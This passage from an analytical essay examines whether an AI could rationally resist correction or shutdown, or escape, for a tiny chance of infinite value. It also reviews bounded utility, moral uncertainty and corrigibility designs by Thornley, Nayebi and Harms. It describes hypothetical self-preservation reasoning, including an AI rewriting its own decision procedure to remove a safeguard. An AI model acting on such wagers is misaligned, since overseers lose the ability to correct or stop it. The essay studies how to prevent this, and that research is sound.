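With a cut-off of one in a trillion, the chain needs about a trillion gambles, and Tarsney allows that such long cycles would be hard to exploit. But a fast AI is more likely than a person to face one. An AI that made a million decisions a second would make a trillion in under 12 days. If it ignored an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin at each decision, its chance of ruin by then would be about 63%. Designers would have to apply the cut-off to the AI's whole plan, and nobody knows in advance how many decisions that plan will include.

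### Arguments for taking long shots

Tarsney proves that preference cycles are unavoidable for any rule on which some sure improvement always beats a small enough shift in probability, so they aren't a special defect of quantile discounting. The proof assumes only that every outcome could be at least slightly better or worse, and that an agent prefers the certainty of a better outcome to the certainty of a worse one.

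Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas pose a related problem as a choice between three unattractive options. Suppose someone is guaranteed 100 happy years and can exchange them for a 99% chance of 100,000. Each later exchange also multiplies the prize by 1,000 and the probability by 0.99. Every exchange looks like a good deal, since the prize grows so much and its probability falls so little, but after 2,750 exchanges the probability is below one in a trillion.

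- An agent that accepts the whole series is fanatical, because it prefers a minute chance of an enormous prize to a century of happiness for certain.
- An agent that stops somewhere is timid, because it refuses to give up a small part of its chance for a vastly larger prize.
- An agent that approves of every exchange but still prefers the original guarantee has intransitive preferences. It prefers each gamble to the one before, but not the last to the first.

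An AI whose utility rises by one unit per happy year, up to a maximum of a billion, would accept three exchanges and refuse the fourth. An AI that ignored all probabilities below one in a trillion would accept 2,749 exchanges, trading its guarantee for a chance of about one in a trillion, so the cut-off would barely make it less fanatical. Baker reports other objections to ignoring small probabilities, including Petra Kosonen's argument that an agent that does so either violates dominance (choosing an option that is worse in some states and better in none) or becomes vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off for sure.

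Wilkinson defends fanaticism mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. One alleged problem is that an agent's choice can depend on remote events it cannot affect. If an AI's utility levels off as the total number of happy lives grows, the value of adding more lives depends on how many there have already been, so the AI might need to know how happy people were in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to accept retraining. Even stranger, an agent might know that it would prefer the risky option whatever it learned about the past, yet reject that option before learning anything.

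The obvious reply is that fanaticism is absurd, since hardly anyone would trade a long and happy life for a gamble that offers a one-in-a-googol chance of a better life and instant death otherwise. Wilkinson answers that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable, citing research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. This is a fair reason to distrust the intuition, but it isn't evidence that fanaticism is true.

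The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell found that the debate doesn't clearly favour either side. Some arguments for fanaticism rely on plausible principles, such as that unaffected parts of the world shouldn't influence a choice. These principles conflict with fanaticism in their general form, but restricted versions support it. Tarsney recommends a middle position, on which rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. Agents may have incomplete preferences and settle them as they choose. Such an agent could decline long shots for a long time and avoid a sure loss by remembering its earlier choices. But like imprecise credences, this position would permit the AI to defer, not require it to.

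For designing an AI that accepts correction, timidity looks like the least bad option. A timid AI may pass up an enormous good, but people can still notice this and change the AI. They may lose that opportunity if a fanatical AI resists correction for a one-in-a-trillion chance at a prize.

### Uncertainty about morality

Even if an AI's own values are bounded, some of the moral theories it thinks might be true may not be. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord developed a leading account of how to act under moral uncertainty, which is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to a given theory. Expected choiceworthiness is calculated like expected utility, with credences in moral theories as the probabilities.

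In Baker's example, someone could lie to avoid a trivial social awkwardness. They have a credence of one-third in Kantian ethics, on which telling the truth scores 10 and lying scores −100, and two-thirds in utilitarianism, on which telling the truth scores 1 and lying scores 2. Telling the truth has an expected choiceworthiness of 4 and lying has −32, so the person should tell the truth, even though they think lying is more likely to be right.

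A theory with infinite stakes can dominate this calculation at any positive credence. If the AI also has some credence in a theory with infinite stakes on the opposite side, the sum is undefined. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord admit that this problem "simply breaks" their account if it isn't solved. They hope to borrow whatever solution works best for ordinary uncertainty, but Baker doubts they can. Someone who thinks total utilitarianism might be true can't just declare that every possible moral theory is bounded, because on total utilitarianism the value of adding happy lives never levels off.

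Another repair would be to choose the act with the highest net infinite chance. Baker objects by describing a choice between three prospects. Two of them offer a tiny chance of infinite good, an even tinier chance of infinite bad, and otherwise an enormous but finite amount of suffering. The third guarantees an enormous but finite good. The repair requires choosing one of the first two, which will almost certainly lead to suffering. This is a serious objection to having an AI decide whether to accept correction by comparing net infinite chances, even if its estimates are accurate.

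The AI could instead leave out theories that it knows to be false, even if its credence in them is above 0. This might exclude Pascal's mugger, and perhaps the simulators who promise bliss in an anonymous message. Baker argues that it won't exclude every moral theory with enormous stakes. Any ordinary theory can be turned into a new one by multiplying all its stakes by a huge number. Considered alone, the new theory recommends the same acts as the old one and explains them in the same way, so it's hard to see how anyone could know that it's false.

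Statistical normalization does avoid fanaticism. The method rescales each theory's scores so that they have the same variance, a standard measure of spread, before the agent weighs them by credence. A theory can no longer gain influence by exaggerating its stakes. With only two options, such as resisting and deferring, the agent simply follows the side with more total credence. (An infinite score has no finite variance to rescale, so the AI would need a finite substitute for it.)

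Baker objects that normalization also removes differences in stakes that should matter. Someone might split their credence evenly between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a religion modelled on *The Big Lebowski* that advises people to take it easy. Normalization would give both views equal influence over how that person spends their money. An AI using it would give a theory on which escaping is slightly rude as much influence as an equally credible theory on which escaping is a catastrophe.

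### Uncertainty about the decision rule

The AI could keep the original moral scores and put a ceiling on the utility it derives from them. Baker considers this a plausible response to fanaticism but worries that the wager could return, because the AI might be uncertain whether to use a ceiling.

Applied to correction, Baker's numbers give the AI a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate moral theory on which deferring scores 10 and resisting scores 5, and a credence of 0.00001 in a theory on which deferring scores 5 and resisting scores ∞. The bounded rule uses a utility function that levels off at 100.

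| | Value under the unbounded rule | Value under the bounded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 10 | 9.97 |
| Resist | ∞ | 5 |

Under the bounded rule, the AI should defer. But if it has a credence of one in a million that the unbounded rule is correct, and it takes an expectation across the two rules, resisting again has infinite value. MacAskill and colleagues have similarly argued, about other disputes in decision theory, that an agent should sometimes follow the less likely theory if the stakes are much higher under it.

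Baker presents this as a worry rather than a proof. There is no accepted theory of how to weigh decision rules against each other, and it isn't clear that a value of 10 under one rule means the same as a value of 10 under another. Someone could also take what Baker calls a hard externalist view, on which an agent ought to follow the correct decision rule whatever it believes about decision rules. On that view, if the bounded rule is correct, the AI's doubts about it are irrelevant.

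An AI can follow a bounded rule without being certain that the rule is correct, as a judge can apply a law she doubts is wise. Its credence in the unbounded rule affects its behaviour only if its designers or its training have given it a further procedure that weighs rules by credence. If designers want such a procedure, they can put a ceiling on that too. A critic can then question the new ceiling, but an actual system has a finite number of such procedures.

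This reply is less secure for an AI that can rewrite its own decision procedure. Such an AI might persuade itself to remove the ceiling, so its overseers would need to be able to stop it, which is the ability the ceiling was meant to protect. But removing the ceiling would bring back the counter-hypotheses along with the wager, so the wager wouldn't automatically favor resisting correction.

### Designs that keep shutdown off the scale

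Some researchers want to prevent an AI from trading deference against its other goals. Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent may prefer a productive one-year life to an unproductive one, but it has no preference between any one-year life and any two-year life, and it chooses between them at random.

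Real choices are usually between gambles in which each length has some probability. Thornley shows that, under further conditions, the agent compares the gambles one length at a time and ignores how likely each length is.

| | If shutdown comes today | If shutdown comes next year |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | Worth 10 (90% likely) | Worth 100 (10% likely) |
| Resist | Worth 9 (10% likely) | Worth 99 (90% likely) |

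An ordinary maximizer would resist, since resisting has an expected value of 90 and deferring has 19. Thornley's agent defers, because deferring is better whether shutdown comes today or next year. Resisting uses up one unit of resources in each case, and the agent gives no weight to the extra time it would gain by resisting.

Replacing 100 and 99 with ∞ doesn't change the result. Resisting and deferring then tie if shutdown comes next year, and deferring is still better if it comes today. So an infinite good that the AI could reach only by operating longer gives it no reason to resist.

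Thorstad objects to this same feature. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button gave them more time. The agents did nearly as well as possible for whatever length of game they got, but they chose between short and long games at random. Thorstad points out that they would keep choosing at random however many coins the longer game offered, so the loss in performance has no upper limit. That is a drawback if extra time would be useful, but an agent that began to care about extra time once the prize was large enough would be vulnerable to the infinite wager.

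An infinite payoff can still affect how the AI compares its options at a single length of life. Suppose that, if shutdown comes next year, resisting adds a one-in-a-trillion chance that the AI will have started a project that produces endless bliss after it is gone. Deferring is then no longer at least as good as resisting at every length, so the AI may resist. The same could happen if the overseers retrain an AI without shutting it down, because the length of its life stays the same. Thornley's approach removes the desire for more time as a motive for resisting correction, but leaves other motives to other safeguards.

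Thornley's results don't assume bounded rewards. The argument that the agent won't give anything up to change its chances of living longer doesn't require numerical utilities, but the stronger result, that it maximizes expected utility while ignoring the chances of different lifespans, does. The stronger result also assumes an axiom called continuity, which says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An infinitely good A violates this axiom, because any positive chance of it beats any finite B. The stronger result therefore covers arbitrarily large finite rewards but not infinite ones.

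Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, weighs deference against the task but gives deference so much weight that the task cannot override it. The agent has separate objectives, in order of priority, for deferring, preserving access to its off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi proves that, in a one-round version of the off-switch game, the best policy is always to wait for human approval.

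Nayebi calls the ordering lexicographic, which normally means that no gain in a lower objective can make up for any loss in a higher one. Formally, though, the agent maximizes a weighted sum, and the weights have to be large enough for a task reward that lies between −B and B for some finite B. If B is 100 and the task has a weight of 1, the conditions allow weights of 403 for deference, 300 for switch access, 202 for truthfulness and 201 for avoiding irreversible effects. Waiting for approval instead of acting alone then gains 2 × 403 = 806 points on deference. The most the agent could lose on truthfulness, irreversible effects and the task together is 404 + 201 + 200 = 805 points, so waiting scores at least one point higher.

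If the task reward could reach 1,000, those weights would be too small, and if it could be infinite, no finite weights would be large enough. The proof excludes the infinite wager by assuming that its payoff can't occur. Under that assumption, it achieves more than an ordinary ceiling does, because even certainty of the best possible task outcome wouldn't justify acting without approval. The AI therefore doesn't have to estimate whether a small asymmetry is small enough. A true lexicographic ordering, like the strict priority Benavoli and colleagues propose, could do the same without limiting the task reward.

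Designers can clip the reward signal during training to keep it between −B and B. This doesn't guarantee that the trained system will have bounded values, since it may learn to pursue something other than the signal.

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, in which the agent multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ for each round of delay. The theorem requires certain safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward in one round. As the paper defines the margins, the smallest is always less than a fifth of that reward, so the conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/11. Such an agent values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now, and an endless series of equal rewards at no more than 1.1 times the first. An agent that discounts this steeply has almost no interest in an endless future, but it would also plan poorly.

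Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. The AI would do useful work because its human principals asked for it, and would have no separate wish for the work to succeed that could conflict with being corrected. The prospect of an infinite payoff from the work would therefore give it no reason to resist correction. Even if it believed that escaping would fill the universe with happy minds, it would have no reason of its own to escape.

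Harms proposes a research strategy, not a theorem with assumptions about rewards that one could check. Whether an infinite payoff could affect the AI's decisions depends on how the developers specify its goal. If the AI tried to maximize the total amount of successful human correction over all time, it might resist one correction today for a tiny chance of making infinitely many possible later. To avoid this, it would have to care about accepting the current correction rather than about the total.
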